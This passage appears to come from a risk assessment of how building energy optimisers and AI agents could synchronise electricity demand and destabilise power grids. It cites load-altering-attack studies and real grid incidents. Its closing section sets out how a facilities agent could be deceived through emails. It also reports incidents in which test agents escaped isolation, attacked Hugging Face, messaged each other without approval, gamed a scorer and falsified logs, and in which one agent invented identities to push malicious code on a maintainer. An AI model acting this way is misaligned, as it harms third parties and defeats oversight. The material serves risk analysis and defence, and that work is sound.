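where p is the wholesale price, R is the national demand left over after wind, solar and storage (including the cars) have done their part, a is a constant fitted to German prices in 2025, and ε is whatever R does not explain. He then looked for the point at which the cars' schedules and the prices they cause are consistent with each other.

Hirth simulated a local grid of 100 homes, half of which had an electric car that charged according to the price. The local peak rose by 260% with fixed prices and by 5% with responsive prices. Both figures are adjusted for the extra 18% of electricity that the cars use. Without that adjustment, the 5% rise would be about 25%.

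This is reassuring for a national fleet, provided that its owners are spread evenly. If only a quarter of local grids have the cars, demand there barely affects the national price, and the local peak rises by 78%. The result also assumes that electricity retailers correctly predict their customers' response when they buy power, and Hirth mentions anecdotal evidence that today's retailers don't. The paper is a preprint, and its main model works in whole hours, so it cannot show how abruptly demand jumps when an hour begins.

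The correction is much weaker for the 10,000 buildings than for Hirth's national fleet of 9.5 million price-following cars, which has 105 GW of charging power. In Hirth's equation, adding 500 MW when R is 40 GW raises the price by about 0.4 euro cents per kWh. That would not close a gap of several pence between one hour and the next. If the price is false, there is no correction, because a forecast of 15 pence stays at 15 pence however many buildings respond.

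Cars are also an imperfect stand-in for buildings. A car battery can hold its charge for days, while a warm office starts to cool immediately, so heating can be shifted by hours at most. But on a cold day every building needs heat at the same time. The closest evidence in Hirth's review is a simulation by Hein and colleagues of a rural German grid with heat pumps as well as cars. When 30% of homes had them and the software scheduled them by price, the load on the local transformer reached 253% of its rating, compared with 38% with neither technology. The simulation used a fixed price, so the 253% figure is probably too high for the reason Hirth gives.

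### Rebound after demand response

Heating has a second source of synchronised peaks. When an aggregator switches off a group of heat pumps for an hour, the rooms cool down, and afterwards the pumps run harder to catch up. Engineers call this the rebound. (Hirth uses the same word for the new peak in cheap hours.)

*Demand Response by Aggregates of Domestic Water Heaters* (2023) describes a simulation in which a controller lowered the temperature setting of a group of water heaters by about 2.8°C to reduce their demand. When the controller restored the normal setting all at once, demand rose above its usual level for about an hour, by about as much as it had fallen. Demand did not rebound when the controller restored the setting gradually.

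*Large-Scale Demonstration of Precise Demand Response Provided by Residential Heating Systems* (2018) reports similar results from tests on real heat pumps. Releasing all the pumps at the same moment produced a rebound of 64.8 kW, while releasing them one after another kept it below 32.6 kW.

Learned controllers can produce rebounds too. In *MARL-iDR* (2023), software trained by reinforcement learning offered simulated households incentives to use less electricity at the daily peak, which would otherwise have been 102.7 kW. After the incentives stopped, demand rose to a second peak of 90.7 kW, which was still above the target. A simpler, short-sighted method in the same comparison produced no rebound.

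Rebound complicates efforts to stop a harmful chain. Suppose a platform operator discovers that an intruder has switched off thousands of heat pumps and cancels the command for all of them at once. The rooms are cold by then, so the pumps all start together, and the operator has caused a second swing in demand on the grid.

### How much altered data can change a schedule

The most direct evidence on false inputs comes from industry. In *Does Demand Response Increase Vulnerability to Cyber Attacks by Adversarial Data Modifications?*, Kortmann and Cramer (2026) trained a neural network to predict the next day's German electricity prices from forecasts of demand, wind and solar output and from the previous day's prices. They altered those inputs, gave the distorted price forecast to a program that schedules a factory, and calculated what the schedule would have cost at the true prices. Most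 of the tests covered November 2024.

The factory program solves nearly the same problem as a building optimiser. It minimises the sum of price times power, subject to limits on the plant's power and how fast that power may change, and to a daily production requirement. The plant stores finished product in a tank, much as a building stores heat in its walls. The tank can't overflow or run dry, and it must end the day half full, as it began.

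Kortmann and Cramer applied this to four processes that use electricity to make or refine a material. The savings are relative to running the plant at constant power all month. The last column, calculated from the costs they report, shows the share of those savings that remained after alterations they judged too small for a person to notice.

| Process | Normal power (MW) | Saving from demand response | Share of saving kept |
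|---|---|---|---|
| Copper | 15 | 6.6% | 96% |
| Chlor-alkali (chlorine and caustic soda) | 2.3 | 4.7% | 93% |
| Aluminium | 90 | 4.1% | 94% |
| Hydrogen from water | 100 | 10.9% | 95% |

Alterations five times as large wiped out most of the savings and left the aluminium plant worse off than if it had ignored prices. Kortmann and Cramer consider changes of that size easy to spot. They judged what was easy to spot by looking at the altered forecasts, but did not test whether plant staff or detection software would notice the changes.

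They compared two kinds of alteration. The first aimed for the largest possible error in the price forecast, and the second tried to reverse the day's pattern so that expensive hours looked cheap. The first distorted the forecast two to three times as much but cost the plants far less, because it mostly pushed the whole day's prices up or down together. The same happens in the four-hour example. An alarm triggered by a high average forecast error would therefore respond most to the less damaging kind.

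Building optimisers solve a scheduling problem of the same form, so small price changes will often leave their schedules unchanged too. The alterations did more harm in winter, which is also when heat pumps have the most demand to shift. In summer, solar power gives German prices a strong daily pattern that is hard to reverse. But many building optimisers use a published tariff and have no price-forecasting network to mislead. Kortmann and Cramer also assumed that the attacker had complete knowledge of that network, which they say is difficult to obtain. They expect that better-designed alterations could cause larger losses, so their figures are not a worst case.

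The more serious gap is that the study measured only financial effects at individual plants. It does not report how many megawatts of demand moved, or what happens when many sites receive the same altered data. In the version of the example where hour 1 truly costs 26.4 pence, running steadily at 25 kW would cost £25.10. The optimiser saves £2.10 with a correct forecast and £1.90 with the false one. The owner keeps 90% of the saving, about as much as the factories did, while 10,000 buildings move 500 MW into the wrong hour. The study's results are therefore reassuring about a factory's costs, but they give a grid operator little reassurance.

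### What would be lost without such control

A building owner could avoid most of these problems by running the heating on a timer and ignoring prices. *The use of AI for improving energy security* (van Soest, Arciniegas Rueda and colleagues, 2024), a report from the research institute RAND Europe, gives an idea of what would be lost. The report adds several uses of AI to a computer model of the power system, covering one very cold week in Europe when the grid had difficulty supplying enough power to keep homes warm.

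Load reduction uses AI to adjust the heating and cooling of commercial and industrial buildings so that they hold their temperature with less energy. It more than doubled the grid's energy reserves that week and cut average costs by about 10%. Load shifting, which moves consumption to cheaper hours, had little effect on prices, but it improved reserves and prevented sharp fluctuations in demand.

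That last result seems to contradict the studies of herding. The likely reason is that it comes from PyPSA, a model normally used to find the cheapest way to run a whole power system. Such a model places shifted demand where the system has room for it, whereas thousands of separate optimisers, each cutting its own bill, don't coordinate in this way. RAND's figure is better read as what load shifting could achieve if it were well coordinated. It also covers a single cold week, which is weak evidence about the rest of the year.

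The European Commission has a much larger estimate. It expects flexible demand to save EU consumers more than €71 billion a year, or 64% of their electricity consumption costs, according to The Brussels Times' *New EU roadmap says digital energy tools could cut consumer costs*. That estimate covers consumers' savings, whereas RAND's finding was about prices. A household that moves its washing to a cheap hour pays less even if the market price doesn't change.

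The benefits may not keep growing as more of the system adopts AI. van Soest and colleagues found that combining several applications did not necessarily improve energy security in every respect. In later RAND simulations, a power grid performed well until a critical mass of grid operators used AI. Performance then slipped, as operators without AI struggled to respond to the others' unexpected moves. Those simulations concerned the companies that run grids, so they are only indirect evidence about buildings.

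In RAND's model, the 10% saving came from using less energy, which doesn't require a building to follow a shared price. An owner could therefore limit how strongly the optimiser reacts to prices and still keep much of the saving. The building could still be exposed to a bad weather forecast or a misused control platform, because even software that only reduces consumption may rely on forecasts and a control platform.

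## Estimating what a change in demand does to the grid

In the earlier example, a false price moves 500 MW of heating into the wrong hour. The resulting drop in grid frequency would depend on the energy stored in the grid's spinning machines, the reserve that is ready, and whatever else goes wrong in the same minute. A short formula can estimate the drop during the first second. Estimating what happens after that requires simulations, and researchers disagree about what those show.

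### The first second

If 10,000 heat pumps start together, no power station can raise its output in the same instant. The extra energy comes from machines already spinning on the grid, which slow down as they give it up. Frequency follows their speed, so at first it falls at this rate:

rate of change of frequency = f × P / (2 × E)

Here f is the nominal frequency in hertz, P is the imbalance in gigawatts, and E is the energy stored in the spinning machines, in gigawatt-seconds (GW·s). One GW·s is the energy a 1 GW power station produces in a second. The formula has a 2 because stored energy depends on the square of speed, so a machine that loses 1% of its speed loses about 2% of its energy.

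For a 50 Hz grid with 120 GW·s stored, the results are:

| Sudden rise in demand | Buildings at 50 kW each | Initial fall (Hz per second) | Time to fall by 0.5 Hz if nothing responds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 MW | 10,000 | 0.10 | 4.8 seconds |
| 1,320 MW | 26,400 | 0.28 | 1.8 seconds |

The last column shows how long other equipment has to respond. It isn't a forecast, because on a real grid some equipment always responds. A sudden drop in demand works the same way, except that frequency rises.

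The 120 GW·s is a round number. *Load-Altering Attacks Against Power Grids* (Maksud and Lakshminarayana, 2025) reports that NESO, the British grid operator, now aims to keep at least 96 GW·s of inertia on the grid, compared with 140 in 2022. At 96 GW·s, the frequency initially falls by 0.13 Hz per second for 500 MW and 0.34 for 1,320 MW.

This rate matters because some small generators disconnect themselves when frequency changes too fast, as happened in Britain in August 2019. Their old limit was 0.125 Hz per second, sustained for more than half a second. A programme to change their settings is raising the limit to 0.5 Hz per second, and to 1 in some places. A 500 MW step would have stayed just within the old limit with 120 GW·s of inertia, but slightly exceeded it with 96 GW·s unless reserve slowed the fall within that half second.

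### How reserve stops the fall

Inertia slows the fall but can't stop it. That takes extra power, and much of the fast reserve supplies it in proportion to the problem: the further frequency moves from 50 Hz, the more power the equipment delivers. If R is the reserve and D is the deviation at which all of it is running, frequency settles at a deviation of

P × D / R, as long as P is no larger than R.

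Suppose a 50 Hz grid has 1,000 MW of reserve that reaches full output when frequency is 0.5 Hz low. A 500 MW shortage uses half of the reserve, so frequency settles at 49.75 Hz. It first dips lower because the reserve takes a moment to respond. With only 400 MW of reserve, frequency would keep falling until load shedding or something else made up the missing 100 MW.

Batteries can respond to a rise in demand in about a second. Power stations take a few seconds, as their controllers feed more steam, gas or water to the turbines. *Protecting the Grid against IoT Botnets of High-Wattage Devices* (Soltan, Mittal and Poor, 2018) describes a slower stage that begins within minutes, when the operator changes the generators' targets to bring frequency back to its nominal value.

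Britain holds enough reserve to lose 1,320 MW suddenly and keep frequency within 0.5 Hz of its target. A 500 MW step is 38% of that loss, so the grid should absorb it on an ordinary day. Equalling the full loss would take 26,400 buildings all starting at once. The 1,320 MW figure comes from Help Net Security's *A battery storage cyberattack would look exactly like a badly tuned controller*, a trade-press article based on an interview with a security vendor. The article also gives a higher ceiling of 1.8 GW for rarer events. Assessors should check both figures against NESO's current standards before relying on them. The load-shedding trigger of 48.8 Hz is better supported, since Maksud and Lakshminarayana give the same value as the article.

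Operators hold this reserve for one large failure at a time. If a 1,320 MW power station tripped just as the heat pumps started, the shortage would be 1,820 MW, above even the higher ceiling.

### Speed, location and repetition

The same 500 MW increase could be harmless or dangerous, depending on how quickly it happens. If the heat pumps started at random moments over ten minutes, demand would rise by less than 1 MW a second, and ordinary generators could keep up.

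Spreading an increase in demand over even a few seconds reduces its effect on the grid. In a simulation of the British grid, Maksud and Lakshminarayana found that adding 881 MW of demand in a single step pushed frequency below 49.8 Hz, the lower limit of NESO's normal range. When they split the same increase into three steps over five seconds, frequency stayed within the range. With 1,541 MW, the grid had to shed load either way, but spreading out the increase postponed this from about 28 seconds into the simulation to 85. Maksud and Lakshminarayana therefore suggest building response delays into smart devices.

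The location of a change in demand has little effect on the lowest frequency, which is nearly the same across a connected grid. Maksud and Lakshminarayana applied an 881 MW change in demand in five different parts of the country, and the lowest frequency varied by only 0.01 Hz. But the steepness of the initial fall varied by a factor of four, which would affect equipment that reacts to the rate of change. The frequency formula also leaves out which power lines carry the extra load and where voltage changes, both of which depend on location.

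Repeated changes are harder to analyse because a grid's controls correct every disturbance with a short delay, so a new change may arrive while they are still correcting the last one. Lakshminarayana, Adhikari and Maple (2020), in *Analysis of IoT-Based Load Altering Attacks Against Power Grids*, showed mathematically that a series of changes can make these controls unstable, whereas a single step is dangerous because it can take frequency past a safe limit. They also calculated the smallest amount of demand that defenders would have to protect at each point of a test grid to prevent both. Repeated changes can also happen without an attacker. Kwon, Mukherjee and Adetola (2025), in *Operational Risks in Grid Integration of Large Data Center Loads*, cite a documented case of oscillations that came from data centres' own computing work.

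### Blackout or controlled disconnection?

In 2018 Soltan, Mittal and Poor published *BlackIoT*, which simulated someone switching large numbers of air conditioners and water heaters on or off at once. Their follow-up paper summarizes two ways this could lead to a large blackout.

A change in demand can cause wider failures through the grid's frequency or its power lines. If frequency moves far enough from its normal value, generators disconnect to avoid damage, which makes a shortage worse, and the grid can collapse within seconds. Lines can overload even if frequency stays stable, because power takes different routes through the network as generators raise their output to meet new demand. A line that carries more than its limit trips, its power moves to neighbouring lines, and those may trip as well.

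Huang, Cardenas and Baldick replied in 2019 with *Not Everything Is Dark and Gloomy*, which repeated the exercise with the protective equipment that real grids have, including automatic load shedding. Large attacks could still disconnect generators or split the grid into separate parts, but the usual result was a controlled loss of power to some customers instead of a general blackout.

The disagreement about frequency is about which equipment acts first. *The Dark Side of Flexibility* (Myrén, Afzal and Asplund, 2025) reports that in Sweden, load shedding begins at 48.8 Hz and large power stations disconnect at 47.5 Hz. The relays therefore have a margin of 1.3 Hz in which to cut demand before the generators disconnect. Huang and colleagues have the better argument on this point, because a simulation that omits the relays will show frequency falling straight through that margin.

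Their reply is less convincing for cases it did not test. Goodridge, Lakshminarayana and Zocca (2023), in *Uncovering Load-Altering Attacks Against N-1 Secure Power Grids*, object that it covered only a few scenarios, such as a change spread evenly over the whole network, and only a few levels of demand. In addition, load shedding responds to low frequency, so it may not help when a line is overloaded.

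The most reassuring results on line overloads come from Soltan and colleagues themselves. On a standard test model of the New England grid, they looked for generator settings that would keep every line within its limit even if demand changed by up to 8% at every location. Such settings existed and raised operating costs by no more than 2% or 6%, depending on the method. If the operator instead let lines exceed their limits for a few minutes and then corrected the flows, the grid could handle changes of up to 9.6%. By comparison, 1,320 MW is about 3% of the 40 GW demand in the British model. The calculations use a simplified model of power flow, and a real network with a line already out for repair would tolerate smaller changes.

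The two sides disagree about how far the damage would spread and how hard it would be to reverse. Neither claims that customers would be unaffected. The 2019 failure in Britain ended in controlled disconnection, and 1.1 million customers lost power.

### Three later simulations

Operators run a grid so that it survives the loss of any one power station or line, a rule known as N-1. This makes harmful changes in demand rare, and a researcher who tries a few hundred may find none. Goodridge and colleagues wrote a search program that skips harmless cases. In each trial, it picked the share of demand that an attacker could control, a level of overall demand, and a random change at each point of the network. It then simulated the next 60 seconds. If nothing tripped, the program scaled the same random changes up or down and tried again. It counted a case as harmful if any protective device acted,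 even a relay that disconnected a tenth of the demand at one location.

On a 39-point test network with ten generators, plain random sampling found no harmful one-off change in 100 hours of computing. It also found none on a version of the network without N-1 protection. These results don't prove that either version is safe, because the new search found thousands of harmful cases on both. Harmful cases appeared on the unprotected version once an attacker could control 12% of demand, while none appeared below 64% on the protected version.

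A smaller test network, with two areas joined by a few lines, was far more fragile. When its generators were already close to full output, a change of about 6% of demand was enough to trigger some load shedding. Smaller changes could also cause harm when repeated. In the 39-point network at high demand, the average step in a harmful series was about half the size of a harmful one-off change.

The type of failure depended on the state of the grid. When demand was low, frequency changed quickly and generators tripped. When demand was high, generation ran out and relays disconnected customers. A test at only one level of demand would therefore miss one of these failures. Goodridge and colleagues searched only for harmful cases, so their samples show what such cases have in common but can't be used to estimate how likely anyone is to cause one.

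Maksud and Lakshminarayana used a model of an actual grid, a 36-zone version of the British network that NESO publishes. They raised demand in a single step and, by trial and error, found the smallest increase that took frequency to each limit:

| Batteries added to the model | Leaves normal range (49.8 Hz) | Leaves legal range (49.5 Hz) | Load shedding (48.8 Hz) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 660 MW | 900 MW | 1,027 MW |
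| 400 MW | 807 MW | 1,116 MW | 1,431 MW |
| 500 MW | 881 MW | 1,174 MW | 1,541 MW |
| 600 MW | 910 MW | 1,222 MW | 1,633 MW |

Every megawatt of batteries raised the threshold for load shedding by about a megawatt, so in this model load shedding begins roughly when the fast reserve runs out. The batteries in the table are an equal mix of two kinds, one that reaches full power at a frequency deviation of 0.2 Hz and one at 0.5 Hz. With 500 MW of a single kind, the demand increase that pushed frequency out of the normal range was 1,027 MW for the more sensitive batteries and 679 MW for the others, but load shedding still began at 1,541 MW. Putting the batteries in the same zone as the extra demand made the frequency dip shallower for the smaller demand increases.

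The 500 MW from the heating example is below every threshold in the table. But the thresholds are rough, so comparisons between rows are more trustworthy than any single number. Without batteries, the model sheds load at 1,027 MW, although the real grid is supposed to survive 1,320 MW without leaving its legal range, so the model must contain less reserve than the real grid. The model also dates from a 2013 planning document and gives every conventional generator the same inertia relative to its size.

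Myrén and colleagues compared attacks with accidents that Sweden has already had. They used a very simple network with nine connection points and three generators, and checked it against three sudden losses of supply:

| Event | Imbalance | Share of average Swedish generation | Lowest frequency recorded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oskarshamn 3 nuclear reactor, 2011 | 1,400 MW | 8% | 49.36 Hz |
| NordLink cable, February 2023 | 1,675 MW | 9.4% | 49.41 Hz |
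| Forsmark 1 and 2 nuclear reactors, April 2023 | 2,130 MW | 12% | 49.3 Hz |

A 12% rise in demand took the model down to 49.17 Hz, slightly lower than the real event, which started from 50.1 Hz. Across a range of sizes, the results followed a straight line:

lowest frequency = 49.92 − 0.06 × (increase in demand, as a percentage of generation)

The Swedish operator estimated the country's flexible capacity at 1,747 MW for 2025. Matching the smallest of the three accidents would take 80% of that capacity, all under one person's control and able to increase demand at the same moment. Matching the largest would take more than the country has. Myrén and colleagues therefore go further than their numbers support when they conclude that an attack on the scale of these accidents is already feasible. Sweden also came through all three accidents without automatic load shedding.

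The conclusion is stronger for 2030, when the same estimate reaches 8,000 MW and 1,400 MW would be less than a fifth of it. More than half of that capacity is equipment for making hydrogen, which may not be built on schedule.

The formula doesn't apply to other countries. Sweden shares its frequency with the rest of the Nordic grid, so a change in demand equal to a given percentage of Swedish generation is a smaller percentage of generation on the whole grid. The modelled grid also recovered too quickly, in about 12 seconds compared with around 30 for the real grid.

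They also tested a sudden drop in demand of 1,000 MW. Frequency rose to 50.4 Hz without reserve and stayed in the normal range with it. They modeled the reserve by subtracting its 782 MW from the disturbance, as if it acted instantly. The frequency of a real grid would probably be between the two results.

Myrén and colleagues found repetition less worrying than Goodridge and colleagues did. A long series of equal steps kept frequency swinging but took it hardly any further from 50 Hz than a single step of the same kind. Their model had no protective relays or line limits, though, so it couldn't show whether the swinging would have tripped anything.

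### The loss of 1,500 MW on 10 July 2024

The simulations can be compared with measurements from a real event in the eastern United States. At about 7 p.m. on 10 July 2024, a lightning arrester failed on a high-voltage line. The line's switches reconnected it several times, as they normally do, but the fault was still there each time. The area had six voltage dips within 82 seconds, none longer than 66 milliseconds. The line's protection worked correctly each time.

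Around 1,500 MW of demand disappeared during those 82 seconds. NERC's *Incident Review Considering Simultaneous Voltage-Sensitive Load Reductions* found that all of it came from data centres, which had switched to their own back-up power and had not been disconnected by any grid company's equipment. Some back-up systems return to the grid as soon as voltage recovers. Others count the voltage dips and, after a set number, stay on back-up until someone reconnects them by hand. Many sites used the second kind, so about 1,260 MW dropped off at once and stayed off for hours.

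Each site's protection kept the computers running, as its owner wanted, but the grid operators saw a loss of load they had not foreseen. Operators have traditionally planned for the sudden loss of large power stations, and a fault that removes this much demand was new to them.

Frequency peaked at 60.047 Hz, against a normal 60 Hz, and took about four minutes to settle. The rise was small because the eastern grid is one of the largest in the world. On the 50 Hz grid with 120 GW·s, the formula gives an initial rise of 0.31 Hz per second for the same 1,500 MW loss of demand. At that rate, frequency would rise more than six times as much in one second as it did in the whole American event.

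Voltage rose to 7% above its nominal level because the lines were suddenly carrying less power, and operators had to switch off equipment that normally supports voltage. NERC judged that neither voltage nor frequency had reached a dangerous level, but an analyst who had calculated only the effect on frequency would not have expected operators to need to act.

Power stations may also be unable to reduce their output enough when demand vanishes because, as Power Magazine points out, generators already at their minimum output cannot go lower. A data centre's own event log does not show any of this as a problem.

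A similar loss of about 1,500 MW followed in February 2025, and a much larger one on 22 July 2026, when a line in Northern Virginia failed. According to PJM, which runs the grid there, 2,970 MW of data-centre demand disconnected first, which raised the voltage and caused another 1,099 MW to disconnect. PJM puts the overall loss at about 3,800 MW, or nearly 4% of its demand at the time, and took nine minutes to bring supply and demand back within limits. The grid had no significant reliability problems. The second loss is the most useful detail for estimating harm, because a calculation that stopped at the first step would miss it.

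NERC's review, published in January 2025, recommended that grid companies study how much demand a fault could remove, require realistic computer models from large customers, and agree on how fast those customers may reconnect. It left open whether large loads should have to register with NERC and follow its standards, and NERC (2025) was still raising that question in a presentation that March. By January 2026, NERC had published its *Incident Review* (2026), which covers similar behaviour by cryptocurrency-mining sites.

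On 16 July 2026, six days before the Virginia event, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission ordered NERC to submit a first set of enforceable standards for computing loads by the end of the year. PJM expected that set to omit the most relevant requirement, that sites stay connected through brief disturbances, and expected NERC to add it in 2027. Wind and solar farms had the same problem earlier. They used to disconnect too readily during minor faults, and PJM and its members agreed on voluntary guidelines for them in 2019.

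### Why an estimate may be too high or too low

The heating example shows how much depends on the assumptions. Each row below changes only one of them:

| Assumption | Imbalance | Initial fall (Hz per second) |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 buildings start 50 kW each, with 120 GW·s stored | 500 MW | 0.10 |
| Only 40% of the heat pumps are off and free to start | 200 MW | 0.04 |
| They start evenly over ten minutes | Under 1 MW in the first second | Under 0.001 |
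| The grid has 96 GW·s stored | 500 MW | 0.13 |
| The same platform controls 20,000 more such buildings | 1,500 MW | 0.31 |
| A 1,320 MW power station fails at the same moment | 1,820 MW | 0.38 |

The most common cause of an overestimate is adding up the rated power of every device. The analyst needs only the amount by which demand could change in the harmful direction at a particular hour. A control platform can usually calculate this from its own records.

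Worst-case studies also make assumptions that favor the attacker. *Survey of Load-Altering Attacks Against Power Grids* (Maleki, Pan and colleagues, 2024) notes that researchers often assume an attacker who knows everything about the grid and a defender who does nothing. These assumptions are reasonable for finding an upper limit, but readers sometimes mistake that limit for a prediction.

Results from a small test network can be badly misleading when applied to a national grid. Help Net Security describes an estimate by Centrii, a London security firm, that 11 to 21 hijacked batteries of 2 MW each could destabilise a regional grid. That is 42 MW at most, which would change frequency on the 120 GW·s grid by less than 0.01 Hz per second. The same document puts the number of batteries needed for Great Britain at 400.

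Estimates of the effect on the grid are too low when they cover only one company. Two firms that rent the same control platform may each report a possible change of 700 MW, which looks safe against a secured loss of 1,320 MW, but together they could change demand by 1,400 MW. Estimates are also too low when they assume the full reserve is available, because the operator may already be using part of it, for example on a calm evening with less wind than forecast.

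The frequency formula leaves out local effects. A change of a few tens of megawatts in one town won't noticeably affect the national grid's frequency, but it could overload a transformer or push voltage out of range, so the local network company has to calculate these effects separately with its own data.

Estimates may also cover too short a period. The Virginia event had a second wave, and heating demand rebounds when many cold rooms need heat at the same time. NERC had a similar concern about the 1,260 MW that stayed off for hours in 2024. The sites returned without trouble, but if they had all reconnected at once, the operators would have faced a sudden rise in demand about as large as the original drop.

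## What AI agents add to a chain

A building optimiser responds to a signal in the way its designer chose, for example by heating the building early when the price falls. An AI agent works out its own steps towards a goal, so the same signal can lead to different actions, and an email can influence them as much as a price can.

In this hypothetical case, the property company from the mapping example has 300 offices, with 60 MW of heating and cooling that software can shift. It starts using a facilities agent, which reads tariffs, weather forecasts and the messages that tenants, contractors and an aggregator send to the facilities team. The agent can change settings at every site through the three vendors' optimisers. Its instructions are to cut the electricity bill and keep tenants comfortable.

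### How the agent differs from ordinary automation

Because the agent holds permissions in several systems, it can command all 60 MW, while each vendor could command 20 MW at most. A harmful chain doesn't need an agent, though, since ordinary software can already act on an outside signal at thousands of sites.

A 60 MW step is still small for a national grid. On the 50 Hz grid with 120 GW·s of stored energy, it changes frequency by about 0.01 Hz per second. But the agent's supplier will have other customers, and 22 companies of this size would have up to 1,320 MW between them, which equals Britain's secured loss.

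The agent also acts on text from outside. It reads the facilities team's email as well as the energy price, and has to judge whether a message contains information, a genuine request or a false one. Anyone who can write to the team can therefore try to influence the heating, whereas an email cannot affect an optimiser that reads the price from a fixed field.

An AI agent that plans over several steps weakens one of the optimiser's protections. With the optimiser alone, a false price couldn't push a room outside its comfort range, because the range was a fixed rule. An agent looking for savings might widen the range and then run the optimiser again to get a new schedule. The comfort rule protects the building only if the agent has no permission to change it.

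Finally, the agent works faster than people can check. If it changes the settings at all 300 sites in two minutes, a manager who spent one minute checking each change would need five hours. The manager will more likely see one request to pre-heat every office by 1°C, and approve it because it would be sensible for any single office. The request doesn't give the total extra demand in megawatts or show what other companies are doing.

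### One command, three roles

Suppose the agent tells all 300 offices to heat at full power for the next hour. The vendors' systems would receive the same valid command in three quite different situations.

An attacker could use the agent as a tool. For example, a dishonest employee, or someone using an employee's account, could ask it to raise demand everywhere. This person would need access to the agent but wouldn't have to understand three vendors' software. AI lowers the expertise an attacker needs, according to *SoK*, a review of advanced AI in critical infrastructure from Australia's national science agency, CSIRO (Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues, 2026). The review also concludes that the attacker still needs access to the target, knowledge of the physical process and judgement about what will work. Its evidence is strongest for AI that assists a person, and weaker for AI that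 carries out an attack alone.

An attacker may instead deceive the agent and use it as an intermediary. For example, the attacker could pose as the aggregator, warn of a shortage later in the day, and ask customers to heat their buildings early. The agent would comply, as the company bought it to do with such requests, even though nobody at the company means any harm.

An agent may also work as intended but make choices that combine badly with those of other agents. For example, an aggregator may send a genuine request for lower demand, and agents at many companies switch the heating off until the request ends. They then all switch it back on at the same time, and demand rebounds. Agents are more likely to choose the same plan if their companies use the same agent service.

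A security team that checks who logged in might catch the dishonest employee but would find nothing wrong in the other two situations, because the agent used its own account as intended. Checking the message with the aggregator would expose the deception but not the rebound, since the honest agents received a genuine request.

### The Hugging Face incident

The best-documented cases of agents exceeding their instructions come from tests of hacking ability. In July 2026, OpenAI gave several models a set of difficult cybersecurity tasks. Agents bypassed the controls that separated them from the internet and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. OpenAI let three outside researchers investigate: two from METR, which evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, which studies how to control them.

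*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a message board it had not approved. About 700 of these agents took part in the attack.

The agents could already produce the answers to their tasks, but their transcripts show that they expected an automatic scorer to reject answers obtained by cheating. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the attack was mainly an attempt to learn how the scorer worked. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) puts more weight on agents looking for solutions online. But it also says that, days after they had the right answers, many continued the attack because of what they expected from the scorer. OpenAI's scorer didn't check for cheating,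 so the attack didn't raise their scores.

OpenAI says four patterns contributed: gaming the reward, persisting with tasks that seemed impossible, communicating without authorisation, and adopting goals from other agents. The 898 tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and these made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed on the board. Greenblatt (2026), in a short summary with the same title as the joint report, attributes about 5% of the activity to GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had released. An internal research model accounted for most of the rest. He adds that the agents rarely seemed to be trying to deceive people.

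The message board is the most important finding for anyone who maps links between systems. OpenAI's design had no connection between these agents, so a map based on it would have missed the one they made themselves. Seven months earlier, Darius and colleagues had listed emergent communication between agents as one of four risk patterns in their imagined smart grid, along with herding, unspoken collusion and chaotic markets. The incident shows that agents can start communicating without approval, but not that they would do so in an electricity market.

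One agent paused because running code on Hugging Face's systems seemed unauthorised, but another agent told it to go ahead and gave it six minutes. OpenAI found that agents did not consistently distrust goals that other agents passed on, which suggests that someone could trick an agent into helping to cause a harmful result through steps that each look harmless.

The counts are more reliable than the explanation of motives. The three investigators spent six days at OpenAI and had about 1,300 very long transcripts, so they used AI agents for much of the reading, though they describe those agents as often unreliable. About 7% of the transcripts also contained small falsifications by the agents being studied, so an agent's log can't be the only record of what it did.

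### The 122 test runs

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) found similar behaviour in the same month, in a test that involved no escape. It had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' filters against hacking, in order to measure what the models could do. It ran seven models on two simulated networks. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) breaks down the 19 out-of-scope actions, which the agents directed at real people and organisations:

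| Model | Runs | Runs with out-of-scope actions | Out-of-scope actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 122 | 10 | 19 |

Most of the 19 actions belonged to one sustained effort by a single Mythos 5 agent to get malicious code into a public software project. The agent invented identities to pressure a volunteer who maintained the project, but the volunteer refused the code. AISI said that in several cases the agents had come close to succeeding and only a person's vigilance had stopped them.

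AISI gives several causes, including the agents' persistence and the difficulty of the task. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions made the task seem impossible to solve within the rules, but agents also went out of scope in runs where they had everything they needed. Nobody had told the agents to leave real people alone, because it hadn't been clear that models with safety training needed to be told. AISI can't yet tell when the agents recognised that they were acting in the real world rather than in a fictional test.

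Experts disagree about how far this applies to AI agents in general. In Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*, Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute argues that people built these agents to find weaknesses in software and then ran them in flawed or permissive environments. "You ask an AI system to hack, and it hacks," she says. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the research company Apollo Research, points out that agents from several developers have used methods their operators had not authorised, even though the developers have strong financial reasons to prevent it. Ciaran Martin, the first head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, blames the lack of monitoring.

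Mitchell's objection is strong for buildings, because nobody asks a facilities agent to hack anything, and such an agent would normally run with its safeguards on. But her argument explains the hacking better than the choice of targets. AISI had asked the agents to attack a simulated network, and some of them targeted real people instead.

The feature of the two incidents most likely to recur with a facilities agent is a goal that it can't reach by permitted means. Suppose the manager asks for a 20% cut in the bill when the comfort limits allow only 8%. The agent could report that it has failed, or it could look for other settings it can change. The two incidents justify testing how a facilities agent responds, but they don't show how often it would look for other settings.

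### RAND's simulation of operators with and without AI

The experiment most relevant to honest agents is a RAND simulation of companies that run a grid. *AI-Enhanced Decision-Making Capabilities in a Noncooperative Social Welfare Optimization Game* (Tapia, Colbert-Kelley and colleagues, 2025) adapts an existing model with two kinds of operator. Generators choose how much power to produce, and aggregators choose how much demand to serve. Each operator tries to maximise its own payoff, and everyone's payoff falls when supply and demand don't match.

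At each step, the program picks one operator at random and lets it change its plan, unless a simulated network fault has cut it off. The operator chooses an action a with this probability:

probability of a = exp(T × u(a)) / Σ exp(T × u(b))

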